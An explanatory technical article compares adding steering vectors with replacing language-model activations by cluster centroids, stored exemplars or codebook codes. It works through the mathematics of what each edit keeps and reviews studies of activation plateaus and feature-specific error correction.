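# Replacing activations with centroids, stored examples or discrete codes, compared with adding steering vectors

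## Clusters, directions and two ways of changing an activation

Activation editing is a family of techniques for changing what a neural network does by altering the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing its trained weights. It is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. If altering an internal quantity changes the output, that quantity had a causal role. Edits that work reliably can also be used to control a network, which is called steering. For example, steering can make a chatbot refuse a request it would otherwise have granted, or continue an English text in Chinese.

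Most steering adds a vector to the network's internal state. The alternative is to replace all or part of that state with another value. The better choice depends partly on how the network stores features, which are properties of the input that it has learned to detect and use.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and pass it through a stack of layers. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, and multi-layer perceptrons process each token position separately. Each layer reads the vector and adds an update to it. The running total at each token position is called that token's residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this total into a probability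 for every possible next token.

An activation is the vector a network computes at one layer and one position for a given input. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of the word "bank". Its vector starts out with no information about the surrounding text, so the word could mean a riverbank or a financial institution. If "water", "mud" and "fish" are nearby, attention layers add that information, and the vector comes to represent a riverbank. By the middle of the network, the activation may also encode the text's language, its topic and the word's position in the sentence. An edit meant to change one feature should ideally preserve all the other information, which is context for that feature.

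A list of numbers is also a point in a space with one dimension for each number. An edit moves the point. Every later layer at that token position then computes from the new point, and the change can also affect later tokens through attention.

### Directions and regions

The linear representation hypothesis, the usual account of features, holds that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. In Beckmann and Queloz's example, the farther an activation lies along the furriness direction, the more strongly the network represents the input as furry, with no boundary between furry and not furry.

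"Cat" corresponds to a cluster rather than a single direction. Cats score high on furriness, pointy ears and many other directions, so their activations gather in one region of the space. An activation is either inside or outside that region, even if the edge is blurry. "More cat" has no obvious meaning, so Beckmann and Queloz warn against reading every magnitude as an amount. They argue that, for an entity, distance along a direction is better understood as how salient the entity is to the network.

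Clusters and directions can describe the same activations. In Beckmann and Queloz's account, the cat region is a by-product of many directions. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, instead treat the region as the basic unit. They describe an activation by the region it falls in and its position inside that region. Some of the regions they found in two open models are narrow, such as one for the token "National" in different uses, while others cover a broad theme such as film genres.

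A human concept can span several regions, though. Emotions, for instance, took up several neighbouring clusters, including ones for happiness and surprise, so anyone who wants to move an activation "into the emotion region" has to choose which emotion. When a language model judged the three nearest neighbours of each of 670 regions, 61% of the regions had at least one neighbour on the same theme, and 20% had three.

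### Finding clusters, codes and feature directions

The simplest way to look for regions is k-means clustering. A researcher collects many activations from one layer, picks a number of clusters and places that many starting centres. The algorithm assigns each activation to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of the activations assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The final means are the centroids. Subtracting from an activation the centroid of its cluster leaves the within-cluster offset, which distinguishes it from the cluster's other members.

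K-means returns as many clusters as the researcher asks for, whether or not the data fall into natural groups, so its clusters depend on the settings as well as the network. Shafran and colleagues, whose method starts from k-means and then fits a few directions of variation inside each region, tried 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions. Larger numbers gave a higher share of narrow regions in both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Most of Llama's regions stayed broad even at 32,000, while Gemma's shifted towards individual tokens.

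Vector quantization also uses the cluster representatives as substitutes for the data. It keeps a fixed list of vectors, the codebook, and replaces each input vector with the most similar entry, or code. Engineers developed the technique for compression, because storing an entry's index takes much less space than storing the vector. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) builds it into transformers. The modified networks compare a component's output with every code by cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. They then pass on the sum of the few closest codes instead of the original output.

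A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that learns directions. Its encoder turns an activation into a very long list of feature strengths, and its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results. The SAE is trained to reproduce the original activation while keeping the total strength of its features low, so most strengths are zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was the bridge.

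An activation belongs to one k-means cluster but can have hundreds of active SAE features, each with its own strength. Discrete codes are in between, because several can be active at once but each is either on or off.

### Adding and replacing

Additive steering adds a fixed vector, scaled by a chosen strength, to an activation. The most common vector is a difference in means. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) gives an example from code safety, where the vector is the model's average activation at one layer over a set of safe prompts minus its average over a set of malicious ones. Adding this vector to the activations of a new prompt should push the answer towards safety. Addition removes nothing from the activation, so the information it carries about the context remains in the sum, though a large enough addition may overwhelm it.

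Replacement discards an activation, or a defined part of it, and puts another value there. The substitute can come from three places:

- A centroid is the mean of the target cluster. It represents what the members have in common, but no actual input need ever have produced it.
- An exemplar is one real activation saved from another input. The network certainly produced it once, and it brings along the context of the input it came from.
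- A code is available only in a network built around a codebook. The researcher turns off the code that the input selected and turns on a different one from the same list.

Swapping codes is closely related to copying exemplars. Tamkin and colleagues compare their code swaps to interchange interventions, an established causal test in which a researcher runs the network on one input but replaces an internal value with the one from a run on another input.

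Interpolation moves an activation a fraction of the way towards a centroid, and full replacement is the case where the fraction is 1. Shafran and colleagues interpolate towards centroids but add within-region offsets, because a centroid is a location and an offset is a displacement. This distinction applies to the whole comparison between replacement and steering. Adding a centroid to an activation would give a result that depends on where the activation started and is usually not the centroid.

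### Features as points

Tamkin and colleagues argue most explicitly for treating features as things to swap. They contrast the "features-as-directions" assumption behind SAEs with the "features-as-points" assumption behind their codebooks.

They acknowledge that a direction can usefully express degree, since distance along it can represent the strength of a feature or the probability that it is present. But one direction can hold more than one feature. Its positive and negative halves could represent two features that never occur together, and later layers could even treat low, medium and high values as three separate signals. Magnitudes are also hard to interpret. For example, it is unclear whether a feature is present when its strength is 0.52, higher than on 90% of inputs. And a penalty that only encourages small values still lets the network pass information through features that look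 almost inactive.

A code avoids these problems because it has a fixed length and is either in the sum or not. It therefore conveys one bit, and contributes exactly zero when inactive. When only one code is active at a time, each code also represents the region of activations closer in angle to it than to any other code. Treating the code as a point discards the differences between activations within that region.

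Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge three weaknesses. First, a feature might be spread over several codes, so that codes 1 and 2 together mean happiness while codes 1 and 3 together mean cars. They reply that choosing codes by similarity leaves little room for complex combinations, and that directions can combine in the same way. Second, several features can share one code, which they report seeing in their own models. A larger codebook or a variable number of active codes might help, but they are unsure that either would solve the problem. Third, a code is either on or off, so it cannot by itself represent how positive a film review is. They reply that the network could activate more codes, use neighbouring token positions or reserve different codes for different levels, and that their models predict text well under the constraint.

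The reply about gradation is hard to reconcile with the one about combinations. If a network expresses degrees of sentiment by activating several codes, then swapping one code changes only part of the sentiment feature. A code shared by several features is probably a bigger problem for editing, because replacing it changes all of them. Codebook results also leave open how an ordinary transformer stores its features. Tamkin and colleagues retrain the network with the codebook in place, and they acknowledge that they are interpreting a new network. Features in that network behave like points because the architecture allows nothing else.

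### Why adding a vector is an awkward way into a region

Suppose that activations lie along a single line and the target region runs from 8 to 12, with its centroid at 10. The activations to be steered range from −4 to 4, with a mean of 0, so the difference in means is 10. Adding 10 moves an activation at 0 to the centroid, but it moves one at −4 to 6 and one at 4 to 14, which are both outside the region. Adding any other constant would also leave some of them outside. An activation already at 10, which needed no steering, would move to 20. Replacing each activation with the centroid puts them all at 10.

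Standard steering methods add the same vector to every input. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) criticises them for the naive assumption that every input comes from the group that needs changing. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) argues that a constant vector does not account for differences in magnitude and context between inputs, and can distort directions the model needs.

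Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, compared ways of choosing the steering strength. They found separate basins for English, Chinese and Greek in a Llama model, where a basin is a region in which the following layers draw activations together. They then steered English text towards Chinese by adding the difference between the two languages' centroids. One version used a fixed strength, tuned in advance. Another chose the strength for each activation so that the activation landed at the bottom of the neighbouring basin, and left unchanged any that already appeared to be in the Chinese basin. An oracle that picked the best strength for every activation gave an upper bound.

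| Method | Chinese next token, Wikipedia | Chinese next token, other web text |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned fixed strength | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| Tuned fixed strength | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Strength chosen per activation | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Oracle | 79.1% | 82.4% |

Aiming for the basin improved results, especially on text unlike that used for tuning. The gain over a well-tuned constant was only one to three percentage points, however. Overshooting is a real defect of additive steering, but careful tuning removed much of it on this task.

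The right direction may also vary between activations. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) used k-means to cluster activations that lacked a target behaviour, corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction), and computed a separate steering vector for each cluster. These local vectors pointed well away from the single global one, and they conclude that the global vector is a compromise. Yet in the small Llama model they tested, corrigibility was the only one of four behaviours on which ordinary additive steering beat their curved alternative, with a change of 21 percentage points against 17. Evidently, a single vector is not always the worse choice when local directions vary.

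Overshooting doesn't depend on features being regions either. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer and proved that, as steering strength increases, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. The strength at which it peaks varies with context. Their experiments on eleven language models supported the theory. In practice, anyone steering a model has to search for a strength that is large enough to have an effect but not so large that it ruins the text.

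As Tamkin and colleagues point out, substituting a code spares the user the search over steering strengths. Using a full centroid or a stored example does the same. The edited activation no longer depends on the original one. But the original activation also held context that the network may need to produce a sensible next word. How much of that context does replacement destroy, and how well does it control behaviour?

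## What each intervention keeps and what it discards

A researcher can calculate how much context an edit removes at the place where it is made. Suppose the researcher wants the network to treat an activation x in cluster A as a member of cluster B. Let m_A and m_B be the two centroids and r the offset of x from m_A, so x = m_A + r. Every member of A shares m_A, so most of the context is in r.

### The offset under each edit

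The table gives the result of each edit. A shift adds the difference between the two centroids as a steering vector. The exemplar is a saved member of B with its own offset r_B, and a is the fraction of the way that interpolation moves.

| Edit | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | x + (m_B − m_A) | m_B + r |
| Centroid replacement | m_B | m_B |
| Exemplar replacement | saved activation | m_B + r_B |
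| Interpolation | (1 − a)x + a m_B | (1 − a)m_A + a m_B + (1 − a)r |

Replacing an activation's centroid m_A with m_B while keeping its offset r = x − m_A gives x − m_A + m_B, which is the same as adding the steering vector m_B − m_A. Replacement and steering therefore differ in what they do to r. Steering keeps it, replacement with a centroid deletes it, replacement with a stored example substitutes another input's offset, and interpolation shrinks it.

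Interpolation is also a form of addition, since (1 − a)x + a m_B equals x + a(m_B − x), but the added vector depends on the current activation x. It is the sum of a(m_B − m_A), a weakened version of the ordinary shift, and −ar, which removes a fraction a of the offset r. In their steering tests, Shafran and colleagues tried fractions from 0.15 to 0.80, so at least a fifth of the original activation remained. Their results are therefore evidence about partial replacement, not about replacing an activation entirely with a centroid.

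The offset does not match the context exactly. If most members of A come from news reports and most members of B come from novels, then m_B − m_A includes a change of genre, so even a shift will change the genre. The offset can also contain traces of the feature that the researcher is trying to alter.

### A worked example

In a simplified example, each activation has three numbers. The first two separate the clusters, and the third represents context, here how formal the text is, with 0 as the average. The centroids are m_A = (4, 0, 0) and m_B = (0, 4, 0). The activation x = (4.5, 0.5, 3) comes from a quite formal text, and its offset from m_A is r = (0.5, 0.5, 3). The exemplar, (0.2, 3.8, −2), comes from an informal text.

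| Edit | Result | Distance to m_A | Distance to m_B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4.5, 0.5, 3) | 3.1 | 6.4 |
| Shift | (0.5, 4.5, 3) | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| Centroid replacement | (0, 4, 0) | 5.7 | 0 |
| Exemplar replacement | (0.2, 3.8, −2) | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| Interpolation, a = 0.5 | (2.25, 2.25, 1.5) | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Interpolation, a = 0.75 | (1.125, 3.125, 0.75) | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| Adding m_B | (4.5, 4.5, 3) | 5.4 | 5.4 |

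Only the shift moves the activation to cluster B and preserves its context. Centroid replacement sets formality to 0, which the network would presumably process as ordinary text rather than as missing information. Substituting the exemplar makes the text informal. A researcher could limit that damage by choosing a donor from B with similar context. If the donor's third coordinate were near 3, almost no context would be lost.

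Interpolating halfway removes half the context and only brings the activation to the boundary between the clusters. The crossing point depends on where the activation started. Let k be how far x lies from m_A in the direction away from B, as a fraction of the distance between the centroids. The activation reaches the boundary when a = (½ + k)/(1 + k). In this example k is 0, so it crosses at a = ½. An activation with k = ½ crosses at a = ⅔ and keeps only a third of its offset. One that starts a quarter of the way towards B (k = −¼) crosses at a = ⅓.

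Interpolation still leaves a smaller offset. If a is less than 1, anyone who knows a and m_B can recover x exactly from the interpolated activation. This is impossible with a centroid or an exemplar, because every member of A is mapped to the same point. We would need experiments to find out whether later layers can use context at half its usual size.

The example favors the shift in that the third coordinate means the same thing in both clusters, which might not be true in a real network. In Shafran and colleagues' film-genre region, one direction of variation separates fantasy from other genres, while in the region for the token "National", one picks out sports leagues. An offset that means "fantasy" around the first centroid has no obvious meaning around the second, so m_B + r could keep every number in r and still lose some of their meaning. However, Shafran and colleagues also found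 that adding one region's local direction to an activation from elsewhere often promoted the expected sub-theme. This suggests that offsets carry over between regions at least sometimes, although the evidence consists of selected examples.

### Adding the centroid itself

The last row of the table shows the effect of using a centroid as a steering vector. The result, (4.5, 4.5, 3), keeps the context but is equally far from both centroids, and farther from them than the original activation was from its own. Doubling the strength gives (4.5, 8.5, 3), which is closer to B than to A but 7.0 away from m_B. It also still has the 4.5 that marked the activation as a member of A.

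Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, explain why this goes wrong in real models. Language model activations share a large component, b, that is unrelated to any particular behaviour, so they are not spread evenly around zero. The mean of a target group is therefore roughly b plus the part specific to that group, and adding the whole mean to an activation that already contains b adds b a second time. To avoid this, they first subtract the mean activation on general training text from the target group's mean.

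In GPT-2 XL, the average activations for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories all promoted the same top tokens, namely "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After centring, which subtracts a mean activation, the fantasy vector promoted "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical" instead. Centring also improved vectors added to GPT-J-6B to trigger tasks such as naming a country's capital. At layer 15, it raised average accuracy over six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%, although it did not help at every layer.

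Full replacement avoids this problem because m_B contains the common component once, as every activation should. Shafran and colleagues compared adding centroids with interpolating towards them, using 100 regions in Gemma-2-2B. On a scale from 0 to 2 that combines fluency with relevance to the target concept, addition scored 0.124 and interpolation 0.24. This is evidence against adding a raw centroid, but it doesn't bear on adding the difference between two centroids, because the common component cancels in the subtraction.

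### From replacement to shift

A single formula covers centroid replacement, the shift and much else:

x becomes m_B + M(x − m_A)

The matrix M acts on the offset. If M is zero, the offset disappears and the result is centroid replacement. If M is the identity matrix, the offset is unchanged and the result is a shift. Other matrices can shrink the offset in some directions, stretch it in others, rotate it, or delete only the part in a chosen subspace.

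In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) sorted eight earlier methods in this way, treating each coordinate of the activation separately. Each method multiplies the old value by a number and adds a constant. Six multiply by 1, so they are pure additions. One multiplies by 0 and adds the target mean, which is replacement. Rodríguez and colleagues control the strength of any such edit by moving a fraction λ of the way from the original activation to the edited one. For centroid replacement, this gives interpolation, and for a shift, it gives x + λ(m_B − m_A). The two partial edits move the activation by the same amount on average over cluster A, but only interpolation shrinks r.

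*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) gives a principled reason to prefer the matrix that makes the edit a shift. It proves that the shift is the smallest edit of this general kind that gives the edited group the same mean as the target group. When the means are equal, no linear classifier can tell the two groups apart better than chance.

The edit moves an activation by (m_B − m_A) + (M − I)r, where I is the identity matrix. Offsets average to zero over the cluster, so the average squared movement is the squared distance between the centroids plus the average squared length of (M − I)r. The second term is zero when M leaves every offset unchanged. For centroid replacement, it equals the total variance of cluster A. In the worked example, the shift moves x by a squared distance of 32, and replacement moves it by 41.5. The extra 9.5 is the squared length of r.

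The smallest edit may not be the most effective one, however. A shift gives the edited activations the centre of cluster B but the spread of cluster A. Singh and colleagues therefore derived a second edit, which also matches the covariance, meaning how widely the activations vary in each direction and how their coordinates vary together. The matrix must satisfy MΣ_A Mᵀ = Σ_B, where Σ_A and Σ_B are the two covariance matrices and Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. Their solution is

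M = Σ_A^(−1/2) (Σ_A^(1/2) Σ_B Σ_A^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_A^(−1/2)

For a single coordinate, M is the ratio of B's standard deviation to A's. Suppose formality has a standard deviation of 2 in cluster A and 1 in cluster B. The edit then moves a text that is 3 above A's mean to 1.5 above B's mean. Both positions are one and a half standard deviations above average, so the text keeps its relative position within B's narrower range. If B were the wider cluster, the edit would stretch the offset. As B narrows to a single point, M shrinks to zero and the edit becomes centroid replacement, which is therefore the appropriate map for a target cluster with no internal variation.

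The same formula comes out of optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) sets out the result for two Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters. When their covariances are equal, the optimal map is a shift. *SAKE* (2025) uses an optimal transport map to edit facts. It replaces the final token's last activation h with Ah + b, where A plays the role of M and b is the target mean minus A times the source mean. Some transport methods use more than a single matrix. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), for example, treats activations as points on a high-dimensional sphere and adapts the path to each query.

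The requirement to move each activation as little as possible protects context, which matching the target's statistics alone does not do. In one dimension, scaling by the negative ratio of the standard deviations matches the variance as well as scaling by the positive ratio, but it would turn the formal text into an informal one. In their proof, Singh and colleagues describe their matrix as the only one that satisfies the covariance condition, which is too strong. Abdullaev and colleagues correctly state that it is the only positive-definite solution, which rules out such reversals. Replacing each activation with a random exemplar from B is a more extreme case, because over many draws the replacements have exactly B's distribution but preserve nothing of the original activations.

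Singh and colleagues also tested whether changing the offset improves control. Using short biographies, they shifted the activations of the men's biographies towards the women's and trained a classifier to predict each person's profession. They then measured how much the classifier's success rate differed between men and women.

| Edit | Gender gap, GPT-2 | Gender gap, Llama 2 7B | Profession accuracy, Llama 2 7B |
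|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.168 | 0.143 | 78.6% |
| Shift | 0.094 | 0.139 | 79.7% |
| Shift and covariance matching | 0.070 | 0.085 | 78.3% |

In Llama 2, the shift barely reduced the gap, so much of the usable information about gender must have been in the spread of the activations. Removing that information lowered accuracy only slightly. In GPT-2, the shift accounted for most of the reduction in the gap. When Singh and colleagues used the same two edits to make a larger GPT-2 model less toxic, covariance matching again had the stronger effect, but the text became less predictable to a reference model, a sign of lower fluency. An edit that leaves r intact can therefore preserve part of the feature as well as the context.

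### A different shift for each cluster

All of this assumes one source cluster and one target cluster. A behaviour such as toxicity may cover several, perhaps one for insults and another for threats. Abdullaev and colleagues therefore compute a shift for every pair of source and target clusters and add a weighted mixture of these shifts to each activation, with more weight on those from nearby source clusters. They chose shifts over a full matrix for each pair because they considered covariance estimates from limited samples too noisy. The edit preserves the offset exactly if one source cluster receives all the weight and has a single target. Mixed weights distort the offset somewhat because they vary between activations.

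In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov (2026) proved a limit on how much such a scheme can change. Suppose that 75% of toxic activations are in a cluster at 0 and 25% in a cluster at 4, while 75% of non-toxic activations are at 10 and 25% at 20. One plan moves the first toxic cluster to 10 and the second to 20, which gives shifts of 10 and 16. Another moves both to the non-toxic mean of 12.5, which gives shifts of 12.5 and 8.5. Weighted by cluster size, the average shift in both plans is 11.5, which is the difference between the toxic and non-toxic means.

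The identity holds for any number of clusters and any pairing that is consistent with their sizes. A clustered method can therefore differ from a single vector only through the weights it gives to individual activations. At the settings Abdullaev and colleagues used, the weights stayed close to the cluster sizes. Makarov found the method statistically equivalent to adding the plain difference at every layer.

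### Codes in a network that already discards the offset

In the codebook networks of Tamkin and colleagues, a component passes on only the sum of its selected codes, both during and after training, and drops the rest of the activation. Swapping a code subtracts the old code from that sum and adds the new one, so the swap removes nothing else that the network would have received. Replacing an activation with a centroid in an ordinary network also removes the detail that the centroid doesn't capture, which the network would otherwise have received.

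Replacing an activation with its centroid removes r, which the later layers of an ordinary network learned to use. A codebook also discards information, but the later layers of a codebook network adapted to that loss during training.

Swapping a code can still remove context held in the codes. If a component has only one active code, replacing it changes everything the component passes on. Tamkin and colleagues' main language models use eight codes for each attention head, so replacing one leaves seven in place. But the replaced code may represent more than the feature being changed. For example, in a small model trained on a made-up number language whose states are two-digit numbers, they found codes that responded to a specific digit when it followed a specific state. Replacing such a code can change what the network represents about both the digit and the state.

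### Context outside the edited site

These formulas describe one layer and one token position. The rest of the network can hold copies of what the edit removes.

Replacing the residual stream with m_B at one position, halfway up the network, removes everything that lower layers had gathered there. The streams at earlier positions are unchanged, so attention layers above the edit can restore some of the context. How much they restore depends on how many of these layers there are and whether they collect the same information as the lower layers did.

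The depth of an edit matters a great deal at the last position of the text, because the model predicts the next token from there. Singh and colleagues represent a whole sentence by its last token's activation, since that activation can draw on the entire text. In their toxicity experiment, they edit it after the final layer, as *SAKE* also does. No attention remains after that layer to recover lost information, so fully replacing the activation with a centroid would give the same next-token probabilities for every prompt. A shift, or any map that retains enough of the offset, avoids this.

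Replacing the activations at every position with the same vector, at any layer, would stop the wording of the prompt from affecting the output. The layers above would receive that vector at every position, and attention could only copy it from one position to another. Adding a steering vector at every position avoids this problem because the differences between positions remain.

Another reason Tamkin and colleagues' codebooks do less damage is that they act on a component's output before the network adds it to the residual stream. Swapping a code therefore changes only what that component adds, not what the stream already contains.

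An edit at one site can preserve much of the context and still fail, because other parts of the network may still carry the old feature. In the number-language model, swapping codes at a single multi-layer perceptron changed the predictions much less than swapping them at several together. Tamkin and colleagues conclude that several of these layers jointly store the state.

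## Tests of whether networks treat regions as units

Replacing an activation with its cluster's centroid deletes its offset from that centroid, which matters only if later layers would have used the offset. If the output stays almost the same throughout a region and changes abruptly at its edge, any point in the region can stand in for any other, so a centroid or stored example is a natural substitute. If the output changes steadily with every small movement, offsets matter everywhere, and adding a steering vector suits the network better because it preserves them.

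Psychologists have long tested human perception in a similar way. They check whether two stimuli on opposite sides of a category boundary seem farther apart than two equally different stimuli within one category, a pattern described in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026). To test a network for this pattern, a researcher moves an activation in small, equal steps and measures how much the output changes at each step.

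### How the tests work

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, interpolated between two real activations:

1. Choose two prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in".
2. Run the model on both and save the last token's activations after the first layer, x₁ and x₂.
3. Run the model on the first prompt again with x₁ + a(x₂ − x₁) in place of x₁. Repeat this for 50 evenly spaced values of a between 0 and 1.
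4. After the last layer, measure the distance between the edited run's activation and the original one. Divide it by the distance at a = 1.

A straight line on the resulting graph means that the output changes at a constant rate. A curve that is flat, then steep, then flat again means that each activation sits on an activation plateau, an area where small changes have little effect downstream. The curve runs from no edit to full exemplar replacement at a = 1.

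A straight path has a drawback, because it passes through vectors that are shorter than either endpoint. If x₁ and x₂ have equal lengths and are at right angles, the midpoint is 29% shorter, and the direction turns twice as fast there as at the ends. This alone would bend the curve a little. Many researchers therefore rotate the activation and keep its length constant:

x(θ) = cos θ · x + sin θ · ‖x‖ · u

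Here ‖x‖ is the length of x, and u is a unit vector perpendicular to x that points towards the chosen target.

The choice of output measure can also create a false plateau. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) examined KL divergence, a common measure of the difference between two sets of next-token probabilities. It stayed flat and then rose suddenly even when they edited the activation after the last layer, where no layers remained to create a plateau. They preferred the ordinary distance between late activations, which usually rises gently from the start.

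### Plateaus around real activations

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation Plateaus and Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, rotated real activations from GPT-2 small in random directions. The next-token probabilities barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. When they started from random points with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the probabilities began to change at once. They measured the change with KL divergence in both cases, so the choice of measure can't explain the difference.

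The proposed explanation is error correction. Networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions (superposition), so the feature directions can't all be at right angles. Each active feature therefore causes faint false readings on many others. These errors would build up from layer to layer unless the network suppressed weak readings. A random push spreads over thousands of features and leaves each one below the threshold at which later layers respond.

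This explanation assumes that features are directions. A network that reads directions with thresholds would also have plateaus, so plateaus are not evidence that features are points.

Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that pushes towards other real activations took effect sooner than pushes in random directions. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found that this comparison was flawed because the random directions were built by subtracting the original activation. Heimersheim has since expressed less confidence in the earlier result.

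Janiak and colleagues extended the work to models from the Qwen2 and OLMo families with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They called the flat areas stable regions. For the two prompts about the house, which call for different next words, the output hardly changed, then jumped, then levelled off. For "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was close to a straight line. They infer from this that similar prompts share a region. But a straight line also means that offsets within the region still change the output, even if the total change is small.

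The experiments also used 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from English books. Untrained models with random weights gave nearly straight lines. The jumps became sharper as training progressed and were sharper in larger models. Two-dimensional maps of the activation space showed smooth gradients turning into distinct blocks during training, and some blocks seemed to split.

Stable regions are also much larger than the network's linear pieces. A transformer's multi-layer perceptrons contain thousands of gates that behave roughly like switches. As long as no gate flips, the perceptrons compute something close to a linear function, so each combination of gate settings defines one linear piece. Between one prompt and another in Qwen2-0.5B, the output jumped only once, while hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer flipped. Janiak and colleagues consider this indirect evidence because they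 did not measure the size of any region.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, looked for the components of GPT-2 Large that produce the plateaus. Freezing the output of the attention layers at its average over the interpolation made little difference, but freezing the output of the multilayer perceptrons in the same way removed the plateaus. The plateaus also became flatter, and the jumps between them steeper, with each additional layer between the edit and the measurement.

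A plateau therefore depends on the layers after an edit as well as on the activation. If an early replacement is slightly off, many later layers can absorb the error, but a replacement after the final layer has no later layers to correct it.

### Which pushes leave a plateau soonest

If error correction protects features, a network should be more sensitive to a push along one feature's direction than to a push that mixes several. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction, mainly on Gemma-2-9B. They rotated the last token's activation at layer 2 and measured the change at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short web prompts. They defined the plateau-breaking angle as the smallest rotation at which this change exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the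 largest change that both directions could each produce alone.

They then pushed towards mixtures of the two directions. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the breaking angles for the pure directions, and let φ be the mixing angle, which runs from 0° for the first direction to 90° for the second. They fitted the breaking angle θ of each mixture with

(sin θ cos φ / sin θ₁)ᵖ + (sin θ sin φ / sin θ₂)ᵖ = 1

The exponent p shows whether the pure directions are special. Suppose both directions are equally sensitive. If p is 2, only the total size of a push matters, and every mixture breaks the plateau at the same angle. If p is greater than 2, a mixture needs a larger push than a pure direction does. In the limit of infinite p, each direction has its own independent threshold, and an even mixture needs a push 41% larger than a pure one.

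The comparison covers six types of direction. The contrastive directions are differences in means between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They cover 14 concepts, 10 human languages and 9 programming languages. MELBO searches for directions with the largest downstream effect. The last column of the table follows from the formula for two equally sensitive directions.

| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra push for an even mixture |
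|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6% |
| SAE features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3% |
| Averaged differences between random activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 1% |
| Directions of greatest variance | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 0.5% |

The candidate features are distinguishable from the controls, but the difference is small. For contrastive directions, mean p stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across six models and several choices of layer, measure and threshold. It also stayed above 2 with vector addition instead of rotation. Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception to their results, but plateaus in Gemma-2-9B suggest that the exception doesn't hold for every Gemma model or method.

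The true preference may be stronger, because the directions only estimate the network's own features. In a small artificial network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4. When the directions were tilted until their cosine similarity with the true ones was about 0.8, p fell to between 2.3 and 2.6, close to the values in real models.

But a high p doesn't prove that a direction is a feature. In preliminary searches for the directions with the highest p, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found many that did not otherwise behave like features. They also acknowledge that plateaus might be unrelated to error correction. Training might simply make networks robust, or later layers might move unusual activations back to the part of the space that activations from real inputs occupy.

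The shape of the plateau is probably more useful than its cause for choosing between replacement and addition. With p above 2, the plateau is slightly box-shaped, and its flattened sides face the feature directions. The edges of a region and the directions used for steering are then parts of the same structure. In one example, rotating an activation 30° towards poverty made the model continue a neutral sentence by describing a man too poor to buy food. Rotating it towards a mixture of poverty and femininity made the model describe a homeless woman. Difference-in-means vectors can evidently move an activation off its plateau and still produce sensible text.

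### Activations assembled from SAE features

If an activation is just a sum of features, a researcher should be able to build a realistic one by choosing features from a list. Giglemiani and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small. They encoded a real activation with an SAE, replaced each active feature with another that is active about equally often, kept the original strengths and decoded the result. In a more careful version, they also chose replacements that preserved the angles between the strongest original feature and the others.

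They then pushed real activations towards different targets in steps of 0.5 units and recorded when the output changed fastest. On average, this happened at step 41 for real targets, 43 for the careful imitations, 50 for the simpler ones and 52 for random points. The careful imitations matched the real targets better partly because they were closer to the starting point. As a fraction of the whole path, the results for the two imitations were much more alike, at 56% and 57%, compared with 52% for real targets and 65% for random points.

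As starting points, real activations could be pushed furthest before the output changed. The careful imitations could be pushed about as far as random points, and the simpler ones less far. So a network can respond to a synthetic activation much as it would to a real one when an edit moves towards it, even if the synthetic activation has no comparable plateau around it. Centroids are also synthetic, but this experiment did not include them.

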